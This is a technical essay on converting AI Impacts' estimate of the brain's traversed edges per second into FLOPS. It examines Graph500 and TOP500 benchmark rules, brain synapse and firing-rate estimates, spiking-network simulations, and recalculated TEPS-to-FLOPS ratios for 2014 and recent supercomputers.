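# Converting brain TEPS estimates to FLOPS using Graph500 and TOP500 data

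## What FLOPS and TEPS measure

In 2015 AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, estimated how much computer hardware would match the human brain. The group's *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates how many signals pass between neurons each second and expresses the total in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark unit for supercomputers. Its estimate is 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. *The cost of TEPS* compares the TEPS scores of eight supercomputers with their scores in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) and finds a median of 1.9 billion TEPS per trillion FLOPS. *Brain performance in FLOPS* divides the brain estimate by that ratio to get roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS. Both units come from benchmarks with specific rules, so the ratio depends on what those rules count or ignore.

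### FLOPS, Linpack and the TOP500

FLOPS is the number of floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a computer performs each second, and 1 TFLOPS is a trillion FLOPS. A computer stores a floating-point number as digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. Manufacturers can calculate a theoretical peak from the clock rate and the number of arithmetic units. Real programs fall short of this peak by very different amounts, so supercomputing centres measure FLOPS on a standard job.

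The standard job is Linpack, a benchmark that Jack Dongarra introduced. It solves a dense system of n linear equations in n unknowns, where nearly every unknown appears in every equation. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* prescribes the solution method and therefore the number of operations, which is ⅔n³ plus smaller terms, all in 64-bit arithmetic. The score is that count divided by the running time. A system with a million unknowns takes about 6.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, so a machine that solves it in 1,000 seconds scores about 670 TFLOPS. Operators may choose n and tune their software, but they may not use Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices in fewer operations than usual, or calculate in low precision and refine the answer afterwards. These bans keep the official count close to the arithmetic that the machine does.

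The TOP500 ranks the world's 500 fastest computers by their Linpack scores. According to TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the list has come out twice a year since June 1993.

Linpack is a very regular problem. A processor can load a block of numbers and do a lot of arithmetic on it before it needs the next block, so machines come close to their peak FLOPS. According to TOP500 (2026), LineShine, the Chinese system that took first place in June 2026, reached 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS on Linpack, about 80% of its theoretical peak. It reached 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS, 100 times less, on HPCG, a companion benchmark whose equations are sparse and which needs new data from memory for almost every operation. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, shows nearly the same gap.

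### Why Graph500 exists

The people who started Graph500 in 2010 had this gap in mind. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with links (edges) between pairs of them, such as people and their friendships. Searching a large graph takes hardly any arithmetic. The machine looks up a point, finds its neighbours, and looks those up in turn, usually in an unrelated part of memory or in another cabinet. It spends most of its time waiting for data. A lecture at the University of Notre Dame describes the workload as "No Flops – just Memory & Networking".

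Richard Murphy of Sandia, a US government laboratory, led the Graph500 effort. In Sandia's *New standard proposed for supercomputing* (2010), he said the group was not trying to replace Linpack, but that "it doesn't measure performance for the applications we need". Those applications included cybersecurity logs, medical records and social networks. The announcement also listed the human cortex as an example of a large graph, with 25 billion neurons and about 7,000 connections each, so the benchmark was linked to the brain before AI Impacts compared the two. HPCwire's *Graph 500 Takes Aim at a New Kind of HPC* (2010) reported that the first list was due at a supercomputing conference that November.

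AI Impacts chose TEPS because it suspected that moving information is a bottleneck for the brain as well as for large computers, and because it thought signals between neurons would be easier to count than whatever operations the brain performs.

### The test, step by step

*Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 (“Search”) and 2 (“Shortest Path”)* (Bader, Berry and colleagues, 2017) gives the current rules. The operator chooses one number, the problem scale, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of points. A graph of scale 26 has 2²⁶ points, or about 67 million. Every graph has 16 times as many edges as points.

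A program first generates the edges at random. The possible edges can be pictured as a square table with one row and one column for every point. To place an edge, the program picks one quarter of the table with probabilities of 0.57, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.05, then a quarter of that quarter with the same probabilities, and so on down to a single cell, whose row and column are the two ends of the edge. The uneven probabilities give a few points many edges and most points few, roughly as in a social network. The program then shuffles the names of the points and the order of the edges so that connected points are not stored near each other in memory.

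Next the machine turns this shuffled list into whatever data structure suits its search. The benchmark reports the construction time separately and doesn't count it in the TEPS score.

The search runs 64 times, from 64 random starting points that each have at least one neighbour. Breadth-first search visits all neighbours of the starting point, then all of their unvisited neighbours, and so on outward. For each point it records a parent, the point from which the search reached it. The 64 searches must run one after another and may not share information. Timing starts just before the search visits the starting point and stops once the list of parents is in memory.

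After each search, an untimed check confirms that the parents form a tree without loops, that every link in the tree is an edge of the graph between consecutive rounds, that no edge of the graph spans more than one round, and that the tree covers every point reachable from the start. The check tests these properties rather than comparing the tree with a single right answer, because a point may have several possible parents.

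The score for one search is

TEPS = m / t

where t is the time in seconds and m is the number of edges in the connected component, meaning the part of the graph that the search can reach. One GTEPS is a billion TEPS. The specification averages the 64 rates with the harmonic mean, the usual choice for speeds, which gives slow searches their due weight.

For example, suppose a graph has seven points, A to G, and ten edges: A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–E, C–D, C–E, D–E, D–F and E–F. A search from A reaches B, C and D in the first round and E and F in the second. It never reaches G, which has no edges. All ten edges lie in A's component, so m is 10. If the search takes two microseconds, the score is 10 / 0.000002, or 5 million TEPS.

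### Edges that the search skips

The formula does not count the edges that the machine traversed, because the specification doesn't prescribe a search algorithm and the best algorithms skip most edges.

In the conventional top-down method, the program takes each point reached in the last round (together, the frontier) and checks all its neighbours for unvisited ones. Once the frontier is large, most of these checks are wasted because the neighbours already have parents. Scott Beamer, Krste Asanović and David Patterson at Berkeley devised direction-optimising search to avoid this waste. When the frontier grows large, the program switches to a bottom-up method and checks the neighbours of each unvisited point for one in the frontier. It stops checking a point's neighbours once it finds one, since each point needs only one parent. The bottom-up method is inefficient while the frontier is small,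 because nearly every unvisited point then has no neighbour in it. *Distributed-Memory Breadth-First Search on Massive Graphs* (2017) explains that the algorithm therefore works bottom-up only in the large middle rounds and top-down at the beginning and end.

On the seven-point graph, suppose the program switches to bottom-up after the first round and stays there, with each point checking its neighbours in alphabetical order:

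| Round | Frontier | Checks, top-down only | Checks, with the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | B, C, D | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | E, F | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | 20 | 5 |

Top-down search checks each edge twice, once from each end. With the switch, the first edge checked from E leads to B, and the first checked from F leads to D. By the third round only G is left, and it has no edges to check. The resulting tree is equally valid.

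The skipped edges still count towards the score. The original rules, *Graph 500 Benchmark 1 ("Search")* (Bader, Berry and colleagues, 2010), define m as the number of input edges in the component, including duplicates and self-loops, and the 2017 version follows the same principle. In both versions, the sample program calculates m after timing stops. It adds up the edge-ends at every point that has a parent and halves the total, without any record of which edges the search examined. In the toy case, m stays at 10, so if five checks take one microsecond, the score doubles to 10 million TEPS.

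In *Understanding and Improving Graph Algorithm Performance*, Beamer (2016) compared top-down and direction-optimising search on a two-processor Intel server, using a Graph500-style graph of 134 million points and 2.1 billion edges. A well-tuned top-down search made 4.22 billion edge checks in 2.26 seconds. Direction-optimising search made 184 million checks, 23 times fewer, in 0.42 seconds. It was only 5.3 times faster because each check took longer. The data needed was less often in the processor's cache, the small fast memory on the chip, and the program had fewer memory requests in progress at once.

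Under the Graph500 formula, those times correspond to about 0.9 GTEPS for the first search and 5 GTEPS for the second. The server's score rose fivefold even though it examined fewer edges per second, 0.43 billion in the second search compared with 1.9 billion in the first.

The method works especially well on Graph500's random graph because hubs put most of the graph within a few steps of any starting point. Across twelve graphs, ten of them from real data, the average speed-up was 3.4-fold. *ButterFly BFS* (2021), a paper on searches that run across several processors, puts the share of avoidable edges at 90% and concludes that the metric "is not accurate" as a number of traversed edges or memory accesses. Beamer compares counting skipped edges to rating Strassen's method by the operation count of ordinary matrix multiplication, which at least credits a faster algorithm for its speed. That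 is a reasonable defence for a competition, but the TOP500 forbids this kind of scoring, so a ratio of TEPS to FLOPS divides a score that rewards algorithmic shortcuts by one that excludes them.

This matters for the brain comparison because AI Impacts counts one spike arriving at one synapse as one traversed edge. It describes the benchmark's search as "requiring propagating information across every edge of the graph", which the conventional method did but the benchmark doesn't require. A program that simulates a brain presumably has to deliver every spike, and can't stop at the first suitable neighbour it finds. On Beamer's server, the top-down score would better indicate how many spikes the machine could handle.

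Scores also depend on when someone ran the test. The best Graph500 result rose by 3.5 orders of magnitude in the first two years and then levelled off. AI Impacts noticed that Sequoia and Mira, two IBM machines near the top of its list, already had lower scores on record by June 2012, and suspected that better software explained the later increase. Direction-optimising search, which Beamer describes as widely adopted in the competition, could have produced such an increase, though AI Impacts did not trace the cause.

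### Problem scale

The size of the graph affects the score too. Each step up in problem scale doubles the number of points and edges. In the 64-bit format, each edge takes 16 bytes:

| Problem scale | Points | Size of edge list |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 67 million | 17 GB |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 1.1 TB |
| 36 | 69 billion | 17.6 TB |
| 42 | 4.4 trillion | 1,126 TB |

A good desktop computer can hold the smallest of these. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *ALCF's Intrepid Ranked 1 Graph 500 List* reports that Argonne National Laboratory's Intrepid, which won the first list, searched a graph of scale 36 at 6.6 GTEPS using 8,192 of its 40,960 nodes (the separate computers that make up such a machine). At that speed, each search takes nearly three minutes. Sequoia ranked first in November 2014 with 23,751 GTEPS at scale 41, which implies about a second and a half to search a graph 32 times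 as large.

When the whole graph fits in one machine's memory, looking up a neighbour takes a single memory access, or none if the data is already in cache. Beamer's top-down search used one bit per point to record which points it had visited. This record took about 17 MB for his graph, small enough to fit in the processor's cache, and it cut memory requests per edge by more than two thirds. At scale 41, the same record takes 275 GB, and a supercomputer has to divide both it and the graph among thousands of nodes. Because the benchmark shuffles the points at random, most of a point's neighbours are on other nodes, so most lookups require a message across a network that is far slower than local memory.

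Beamer found that, on the June 2015 list, systems with memory spread over separate nodes often scored 10 to 100 times lower per core than systems with a single shared memory. The largest shared-memory machines lost much of their advantage because they link their processors with networks similar to those that connect separate nodes.

Adding up the TEPS scores of small machines does not show how fast they would search one large graph. An iPad 3 once ranked near the bottom of the Graph500 with 0.0304 GTEPS, about 1/780,000 of Sequoia's score. The iPad searched a graph small enough to fit on one device, and 780,000 separate searches of that size are not equivalent to Sequoia's search of a single graph with 35 trillion edges.

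## Estimating the brain's traversed edges per second

Nobody can run Graph500 on a brain, so AI Impacts treated the brain as a graph. Neurons are the points, and synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, are the edges. *Constructing Neuronal Network Models in Massively Parallel Environments* explains that NEST, a program for simulating networks of neurons, likewise stores them as directed graphs whose edges represent synapses.

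### The case for measuring communication

AI Impacts argued that communication takes up a growing share of a computer's cost as the computer gets larger, because the number of connections has to grow faster than the number of processors for every processor to reach the others quickly. The brain is a very large network, and it also seems to use a lot of its resources for communication. Using energy figures from the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, AI Impacts estimated that at least 10% of the brain's energy is used to send signals along axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output. The brain would probably have evolved to use that energy for something else if communication were not worth it.

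This is suggestive at best. A brain can use 10% of its energy on something that doesn't limit its performance, and AI Impacts conceded that a computer with a different architecture might have a different bottleneck. In reply to a reader's question, AI Impacts said it had looked for figures on myelin, the insulation around long-range axons, as a sign of how much of its resources the brain devotes to communication, but had found no good ones. McCaslin (2018) later estimated for the group that myelinated fibres make up about 20% of the brain's total wiring length.

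The argument has held up well for brain simulation. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. The program sustained 24 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS, about 1% of LineShine's Linpack score and close to its score on HPCG, the sparse benchmark. Delivering a spike (the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends) takes little arithmetic but a lot of scattered memory access. The messages between processes averaged 357 bytes, while network links typically need packets of 4 to 8 kilobytes to approach full speed.

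AI Impacts also had practical reasons for estimating communication. Spikes carry most long-distance signals and can be counted, whereas nobody knows what would count as an operation in the brain. A communication estimate would also be a fairly independent check on earlier estimates of the brain's computing performance by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. AI Impacts interpreted its result as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate a brain at the level of connections and firing.

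### Synapses times spikes

The calculation is a single multiplication:

TEPS ≈ number of synapses × average spikes per neuron per second

The low estimate multiplies 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses by a firing rate of 0.1 per second, which gives 18 trillion TEPS. The high estimate multiplies 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by a rate of 2 per second, which gives 640 trillion. The high estimate is 36 times the low one, mostly because the firing rates differ by a factor of 20, while the synapse counts differ by a factor of 1.8.

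AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015) bases its synapse count on the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It takes 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each from a 2005 article, which gives 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses. The neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy. The whole brain therefore has about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if they are spread in proportion to volume, or 2.3 times as many if they are spread in proportion to energy use. This gives a range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

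Recent sources tend to give lower, rounder synapse counts. *The brain, solved*, a September 2026 Scientific American article by Gawrylewski, gives about 100 trillion, the same figure Feng and colleagues used. That is less than the average of 164 trillion that a 2001 study counted in the neocortex alone in five young men. Still, using 100 trillion instead of AI Impacts' range would lower the TEPS estimate by a factor of only two or three.

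The firing rate is much less certain. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) follows Lennie's 2003 calculation. The cortex uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, per minute. Half of this powers the pumps that keep ions in balance across cell membranes. Most of that half maintains cells at rest, which leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules per minute for spikes. Lennie divided this by 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules per spike and 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons, and got 0.16 spikes per neuron per second.

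Lennie estimated the energy a spike uses by scaling up from rat data, and other researchers disagree about how much energy is available for spikes. One estimated that signalling uses 80% of the cortex's energy, which gives about 1.1 spikes per second in Lennie's formula. AI Impacts thought a cortical average much above one spike per second was unlikely.

AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* extends its estimate from the cortex to the whole brain by assuming that energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate. Under this assumption, the rest of the brain fires faster than the cortex because it uses more energy per unit volume. The whole-brain average comes to 0.29 spikes per second, or 1.8 if the cortex averages one. As a check, AI Impacts used recordings from the visual cortex of cats and macaques, which showed 3 to 18 spikes per second. Electrodes tend to miss neurons that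 seldom fire, perhaps 90% of the total, so AI Impacts divided these rates by ten and got 0.3 to 1.8. It called both arguments weak and settled on 0.1 to 2 spikes per second.

Multiplying the two upper ends counts the energy used outside the cortex twice, first as supporting more synapses and then as supporting more spikes. The same energy can't fully support both. If it supports more synapses, the upper estimate is 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses at one spike per second, or 320 trillion TEPS. If it supports faster firing, the estimate is 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses at 1.8 spikes per second, which is nearly the same. AI Impacts did not make this correction, which would halve its upper bound. With Lennie's 0.16 in place of one spike per second, both routes give a central figure of about 50 trillion TEPS.

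Sequoia's score of 23.75 trillion TEPS was slightly above the low estimate for the brain, and the high estimate was 27 times Sequoia's score. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, put the brain "somewhere between as powerful and thirty times as powerful" as the best supercomputer. The press mostly emphasized the higher figure. IEEE Spectrum's headline was "Estimate: Human Brain 30 Times Faster than Best Supercomputers". ScienceAlert opened by calling the best machines "only one-thirtieth as powerful as the human brain" and gave the range later in the article. eTeknix used the higher figure with a "could" in its title, *Analysing Your Brain Could Be 30 Times Faster Than A Supercomputer*.

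### Is a synaptic event like a traversed edge?

The formula needs the average firing rate at synapses, but AI Impacts used a rate for neurons. The two differ if neurons with many synapses fire more or less often than others. The error could be large because the number of synapses varies widely between neurons. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du et al., 2024) describes a model with 86 billion neurons, 69 billion of them in the cerebellum. Cerebellar neurons had 100 inputs each on average, and the rest had 1,000. If cerebellar neurons fired twice per second, the others fired 0.2 times per second, and all inputs came from within the same region, the average neuron would fire 1.6 times per second, but the average synapse would carry only 0.7 signals per second.

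AI Impacts assumed that the two averages were similar and suggested that someone investigate. Its method gives some protection if they differ, though AI Impacts didn't mention this. The extrapolation from the cortex weights regions by volume rather than by number of neurons, so the cerebellum's many tiny cells don't dominate the average.

The estimate also assumes that a spike carries about as much information as an edge traversal. A spike might carry more if its exact timing matters. One AI Impacts author expected the difference to be less than a factor of two, since doubling the number of distinguishable times adds only one bit. For example, a spike that can fall in any one of 1,000 milliseconds conveys about 10 bits, and half-millisecond precision raises this to 11. The online essay *Brain Efficiency* uses a similar figure of 10 bits per second for the average brain "wire", with up to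 90 for some neurons. A search program passes along the name of a point, which takes 41 bits at Sequoia's problem scale, so it isn't obvious that the spike carries more. However, a simulator does more work when the spike arrives, because it looks up the synapse's strength and delay and changes the receiving neuron's state, whereas a search only checks whether a point already has a parent.

AI Impacts also left out communication inside neurons. It acknowledged that this might make its estimate too low, but argued that nearly all long-distance communication runs between neurons and is probably a substantial bottleneck by itself. Whether this is good enough depends on how much detail a simulation needs. Feng and colleagues describe a mouse-cortex simulation with biophysically detailed neurons that used 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku for 9 million neurons, or about 62 per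 node. Their own simulation on LineShine used simplified neurons and fitted 4.7 million on each node. LineShine's nodes are newer and the programs differ, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a 75,000-fold gap. If the internal workings of neurons matter, counting only synaptic events leaves out most of the computation.

### The brain's problem scale

Under Grace's post, a reader asked how anyone could compare TEPS scores when the problem scales were so different, and what scale would correspond to a human. The question got no reply there, though AI Impacts' longer page compares the two graphs:

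| | Largest Graph500 graph in 2014 | Brain, according to AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 2.2 × 10¹² | about 10¹¹ |
| Links per point | 32 | 3,600 to 6,400 |
| Edges | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The Graph500 problem scale comparable to the brain depends on whether one matches neurons or synapses. A graph with as many vertices as the brain has neurons would have a scale of about 36.5. One with as many edges as the brain has synapses would have a scale of 43 or 44, compared with 41 for Sequoia.

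AI Impacts considered edges more important. It pointed out that ten connected points with ten links each behave much like one point with about ninety links, so how a graph divides its edges among points should make little difference. It guessed that the work needed for a search grows with the number of edges times the logarithm of that number. By that rule, each edge of a brain-sized graph would take only 5 to 7% more work than an edge of Sequoia's graph. AI Impacts also expected the brain's wiring to be easier to traverse than a random graph, because more of its connections are local.

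Work by Lu and colleagues gives some support to this last point. They divided the brain into small blocks and found connections between only 0.72% of the possible pairs. They also cut the heaviest traffic between processors by up to half by placing neurons carefully. But the brain's unevenness also means that busy regions can overload the processors that handle them.

Memory is a more serious problem. At Graph500's 16 bytes per edge, the brain's edge list would take 2.9 to 5.1 petabytes. *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014) lists Sequoia's memory as 1.5 petabytes. So Sequoia could match the low estimate of the brain's TEPS without being able to hold the brain's graph in memory. Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy likewise lists memory and memory bandwidth as separate requirements for matching the brain.

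Simulators can use less of this memory by doing more computation. Feng and colleagues' program recreates synapses from a random-number seed when it needs them. In a test, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the baseline. The program can recreate synapses this way because they never change, whereas a simulation of a brain that learns would have to store the changes.

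### Searching once and firing repeatedly

A breadth-first search visits each point at most once, but a neuron fires repeatedly, and each spike has to reach all of the neuron's targets. In the earlier seven-point example, direction-optimising search needed only five checks. If the six connected points were neurons with synapses in both directions, the program would have to make 20 deliveries when each fired once, and another 20 if they all fired again.

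A simulator also has to update every neuron, including those that are not firing, and TEPS does not measure this work. Lu and colleagues advanced their model in steps of one millisecond, so each simulated second involved 1,000 updates of every neuron, or 8.6 × 10¹³ in total. At one spike per neuron per second, these updates would outnumber the synaptic events.

Simulating the brain is easier than running a graph search in one respect, though, because signals in the brain take time to arrive. A search has to finish each round to determine where the next one starts. In Feng and colleagues' model, the average delay was 76 time steps, and their program uses the delays to send spikes early, while the processors do other calculations.

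### How many synaptic events simulators deliver

Large simulations provide a direct test. A program's speed in synaptic events per second of real time is the number of synapses times the firing rate, divided by the time needed to simulate one second. The simulation papers report these inputs but not the speeds, so we calculated the speeds from them.

In 2013, a team used all 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer to simulate 1.86 billion neurons, connected by 11.1 trillion synapses and firing 4.5 times per second. One second of activity in this network involves 50 trillion synaptic events, which is within AI Impacts' range for a whole brain. Kunkel and colleagues give this simulation's running time only in a graph, but they report that K could simulate one second of a smaller network in 10,000 core-hours. That network had 150 million neurons, each firing 7.6 times per second and having 11,250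 synapses, which works out to about 356,000 synaptic events per core per second. If all of K's 663,552 cores sustained that rate, which is a generous assumption, the machine would process 236 billion synaptic events per second.

A rate of 236 billion events per second is about 1% of Sequoia's score on the November 2014 Graph500, and a larger share of K's score, since K ranked below Sequoia.

The result is similar for JUQUEEN, a German machine of the same IBM design as Sequoia. TOP500's *Software breakthrough paves the way for full brain simulations on exascale supercomputers* reports that new software cut the time to simulate one second of activity from 28.5 to 5.2 minutes, in a network of 520 million neurons and 5.8 trillion synapses. The number of synapses per neuron is almost the same as in Kunkel and colleagues' smaller run, so the firing rate was probably also 7.6 spikes per second.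 JUQUEEN had just under a third of Sequoia's memory. If its Graph500 score was also just under a third of Sequoia's, the faster run delivered spikes at about 2% of the benchmark speed.

| Simulation | Spikes per neuron per second | Time per simulated second | Synaptic events per second of real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUQUEEN, old software | 7.6 (assumed) | 28.5 minutes | 26 billion |
| JUQUEEN, new software | 7.6 (assumed) | 5.2 minutes | 141 billion |
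| Lu and colleagues | 7 | 65 seconds | 5.1 trillion |
| Lu and colleagues | 15 | 78.8 seconds | 9.1 trillion |
| Lu and colleagues | 30 | 118.8 seconds | 12.1 trillion |

So a machine of that generation would have needed a Graph500 score perhaps 50 to 100 times the brain's TEPS to simulate a brain in real time with this software. Part of the gap came from inefficient programs, as the more than fivefold gain on JUQUEEN shows, and part from work that the benchmark leaves out. In Kunkel and colleagues' network, for instance, 64% of the synapses changed strength as the neurons fired.

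Lu and colleagues simulated a network of 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. Even their fastest rate is below AI Impacts' low estimate for the brain, 18 trillion traversed edges per second. The simulation's true rates may be half as high, because the average inputs reported for each region add up to only 23.9 trillion connections. The 47.8 trillion figure may count two receptor types on each connection separately.

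Their timings also show that the number of synaptic events the machine handles per second depends on the firing rate. The highest firing rate was more than four times the lowest, but the running time less than doubled. The machine therefore probably spent most of the 65 seconds at the lowest rate on work that doesn't depend on spikes. Extending the trend down to one spike per neuron per second, which is within AI Impacts' range for the brain, gives a running time of about 50 seconds. The machine would finish sooner, but its score would drop to just under a trillion synaptic events per second.

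## The ratio of TEPS to FLOPS in eight supercomputers

AI Impacts based its conversion from TEPS to FLOPS on the top eight machines of the November 2014 Graph500 list. Many of these machines had run the graph search on only some of their processor cores, so AI Impacts first reduced their TOP500 scores in proportion:

scaled TFLOPS = TOP500 score × (cores used for Graph500 / cores used for TOP500)

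The GTEPS/TFLOPS ratio is the Graph500 score divided by this scaled figure. AI Impacts reported a median ratio of 1.9, a mean of 1.7, and a variance of 0.14.

### Rebuilding the eight ratios

AI Impacts showed each machine's ratio only in a chart, but anyone can recalculate the ratios from the two lists. Graph500 gives the GTEPS and the number of cores used. TOP500's *November 2014* (2014) gives the Linpack scores of the five largest machines, and the longer list from TOP500 (2014) adds Fermi. Turing's score is in a copy of the list on parallel.ru, and Blue Joule's is in the June 2015 list on the same site.

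| Machine | Design | GTEPS | TOP500 TFLOPS | Share of cores used | Scaled TFLOPS | GTEPS/TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | Blue Gene/Q | 23,751 | 17,173 | 100% | 17,173 | 1.38 |
| K computer | Fujitsu | 19,585 | 10,510 | 94% | 9,892 | 1.98 |
| Mira | Blue Gene/Q | 14,982 | 8,587 | 100% | 8,587 | 1.74 |
| JUQUEEN | Blue Gene/Q | 5,848 | 5,009 | 57% | 2,862 | 2.04 |
| Fermi | Blue Gene/Q | 2,567 | 1,789 | 80% | 1,431 | 1.79 |
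| Tianhe-2 | Intel Xeon and Xeon Phi | 2,061 | 33,863 | 6.3% | 2,134 | 0.97 |
| Turing | Blue Gene/Q | 1,427 | 1,073 | 67% | 716 | 1.99 |
| Blue Joule | Blue Gene/Q | 1,427 | 1,431 | 50% | 716 | 1.99 |

These ratios have a median of 1.89, a mean of 1.74 and a sample variance of 0.14, which match AI Impacts' results. The standard deviation is 0.38.

Five machines tied for seventh place with 1,427 GTEPS, so a sample of eight can include only two of them. Blue Joule is in AI Impacts' price table, and Turing is a guess for the second machine. A wrong guess would not change the result, because all five machines ran the search on 65,536 cores of the same IBM design.

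### What core scaling does

Scaling matters most for Tianhe-2, which led the TOP500 at the time. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2014), it had 16,000 nodes, each with two Intel Xeon processors and three Xeon Phis, which are accelerators with many small cores. Each node had 195 cores, for a total of 3,120,000. The Graph500 run used 8,192 nodes and 24 cores on each, which is the number in the two Xeons, so it apparently didn't use the Phis.

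Tianhe-2 reached 2,061 GTEPS using 196,608 cores, or 6.3% of its total. Scaling its Linpack score of 33,863 TFLOPS to 6.3% gives 2,134 TFLOPS, and a ratio of 0.97 GTEPS per TFLOPS. Using the full Linpack score would give 0.06. Without scaling, the median ratio for the eight machines would be 1.36 instead of 1.89.

AI Impacts thought it reasonable to assume that FLOPS grow in proportion to cores, but had not checked this thoroughly. The approximation is excellent for the IBM machines. Sequoia, Mira, JUQUEEN and Fermi all reached 10.9 billion FLOPS per core on Linpack, although Sequoia had nearly ten times as many cores as Fermi. TOP500's *EPFL Blue Brain IV* describes a Blue Gene/Q with 65,536 cores that scored 715.55 TFLOPS. Scaling by core count gives the same figure for Turing and Blue Joule.

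Tianhe-2 is harder to scale because it has two kinds of core. Both kinds have a theoretical peak of about 17.6 billion FLOPS per core, but Tianhe-2 reached only 62% of its peak on Linpack. Pangea, a French machine with Xeons and no accelerators, reached 91%. If Tianhe-2's Xeons could also reach 91% on their own, the cores used for the search would score about 3,160 TFLOPS, and the ratio would drop to 0.65.

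### Three designs

Six of the eight machines are Blue Gene/Qs, which use the same processor and network. The sample therefore covers three designs, and the low variance in the ratio mostly comes from the Blue Gene/Qs being similar to each other.

Even the six may not be separate measurements. All five machines with 1,427 GTEPS also took 1,348 seconds to construct the graph. Further down the list, six Blue Gene/Qs with half as many cores all scored 769 GTEPS and took 784 seconds. Separate runs are unlikely to match so exactly, so IBM or one of the owners probably measured one machine and submitted the result for the others. If so, Turing and Blue Joule count as one observation.

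Averaging the Blue Gene/Qs into a single entry gives a ratio of 1.83, compared with 1.98 for the K computer and 0.97 for Tianhe-2. The median hardly changes, but three designs whose ratios differ by up to a factor of two are weak evidence for a general conversion rate between TEPS and FLOPS.

AI Impacts warned that picking machines from the top of the Graph500 might bias the ratio slightly, since machines rank highly there by being good at graph search. Titan, Piz Daint and Stampede were all in the TOP500's top seven but had no Graph500 entry. Pleiades, a NASA machine ranked 36th on the Graph500, gives some idea of the size of the bias. It scored 270 GTEPS on 16,384 cores. Pangea had the same processor model and network type, and if Pleiades matched Pangea's Linpack speed per core, its ratio would be 0.87, less than half the median.

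### Smaller machines and the GPU check

AI Impacts also warned that the ratio might vary with the size of the machine. Blue Gene/Q results show this effect on the same hardware at different sizes. The ratio stays close to 2 from 512 to 16,384 nodes, then falls to 1.74 on Mira's 49,152 nodes and 1.38 on Sequoia's 98,304. Linpack speed per core doesn't fall, so the whole decline comes from slower graph search per core. Since even the low estimate for the brain is about three quarters of Sequoia's TEPS, Sequoia's ratio is probably a better guide than the median to brain-sized machines of this design.

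AI Impacts checked whether the ratio held for less powerful computers by comparing two figures for a Kepler GPU, a graphics processor from NVIDIA. The figures were 10⁹ TEPS, from a presentation, and 10¹² FLOPS, from another source, which makes a ratio of 1 GTEPS per TFLOPS. Both figures are rounded to a power of ten, and AI Impacts had to assume that they referred to similar models.

The Graph500 list that AI Impacts used has much faster results for Kepler GPUs. A desktop machine at the University of Tsukuba with one Kepler-based GeForce GTX TITAN Black scored 35 GTEPS at scale 25. Assuming the same 10¹² FLOPS, its ratio would be 35 GTEPS per TFLOPS. Ordinary processors show the same pattern. A single 24-core node from Tianhe-2's product line scored 9.7 GTEPS at scale 26, a ratio of about 37 if FLOPS are scaled by core count. Tianhe-2 used 8,192 times as many nodes on a much larger graph,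 but its score was only 212 times as high.

The GPU check does not support a constant ratio, because small machines search small graphs without the network traffic that slows down supercomputers. AI Impacts was right to concentrate on supercomputers, since no single GPU could hold the brain's graph, but a ratio of about 2 does not apply to smaller computers.

### Ratios for later machines

The latest Graph500 list we found is from November 2025, and it was still Graph500's most recent in June 2026. TOP500 has continued to publish new lists, but it reports that its top ten systems didn't change between June and November 2026. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives Japan's Fugaku the same Linpack score as in 2025.

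Fugaku, which has no GPUs, is the easiest modern machine to compare. Graph500 lists it at 204,068 GTEPS in June 2025, using 7,299,072 cores. TOP500 (2025) lists it at 442,010 TFLOPS, using 7,630,848 cores. Scaling the TOP500 figure to the Graph500 core count gives 422,792 TFLOPS. The ratio is then 0.48 GTEPS per TFLOPS, about a quarter of the 2014 median.

Frontier, an American machine that gets most of its FLOPS from GPUs, scored 29,655 GTEPS on 8,730,112 cores. Its Linpack score was 1,353,000 TFLOPS on 9,066,176 cores. The ratio is 0.023, about 1/80 of the 2014 median.

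| Machine | GTEPS | Scaled TFLOPS | GTEPS/TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku | 204,068 | 422,792 | 0.48 |
| MareNostrum 5 ACC | 15,737 | 175,300 (unscaled) | 0.09 |
| Aurora | 69,373 | 780,000 (by nodes) | 0.09 |
| Frontier | 29,655 | 1,302,847 | 0.023 |

Core scaling is less reliable for machines with GPUs, because people don't agree on what a GPU core is. Graph500 lists 51,183,616 cores for Aurora's graph search on 8,192 nodes, while TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists 9,264,128 for Aurora's Linpack run. By these counts, the graph search used 5.5 times as many cores as the Linpack run. Scaling by nodes makes more sense. The graph search used 8,192 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes, and scaling by that fraction gives a ratio of 0.09.

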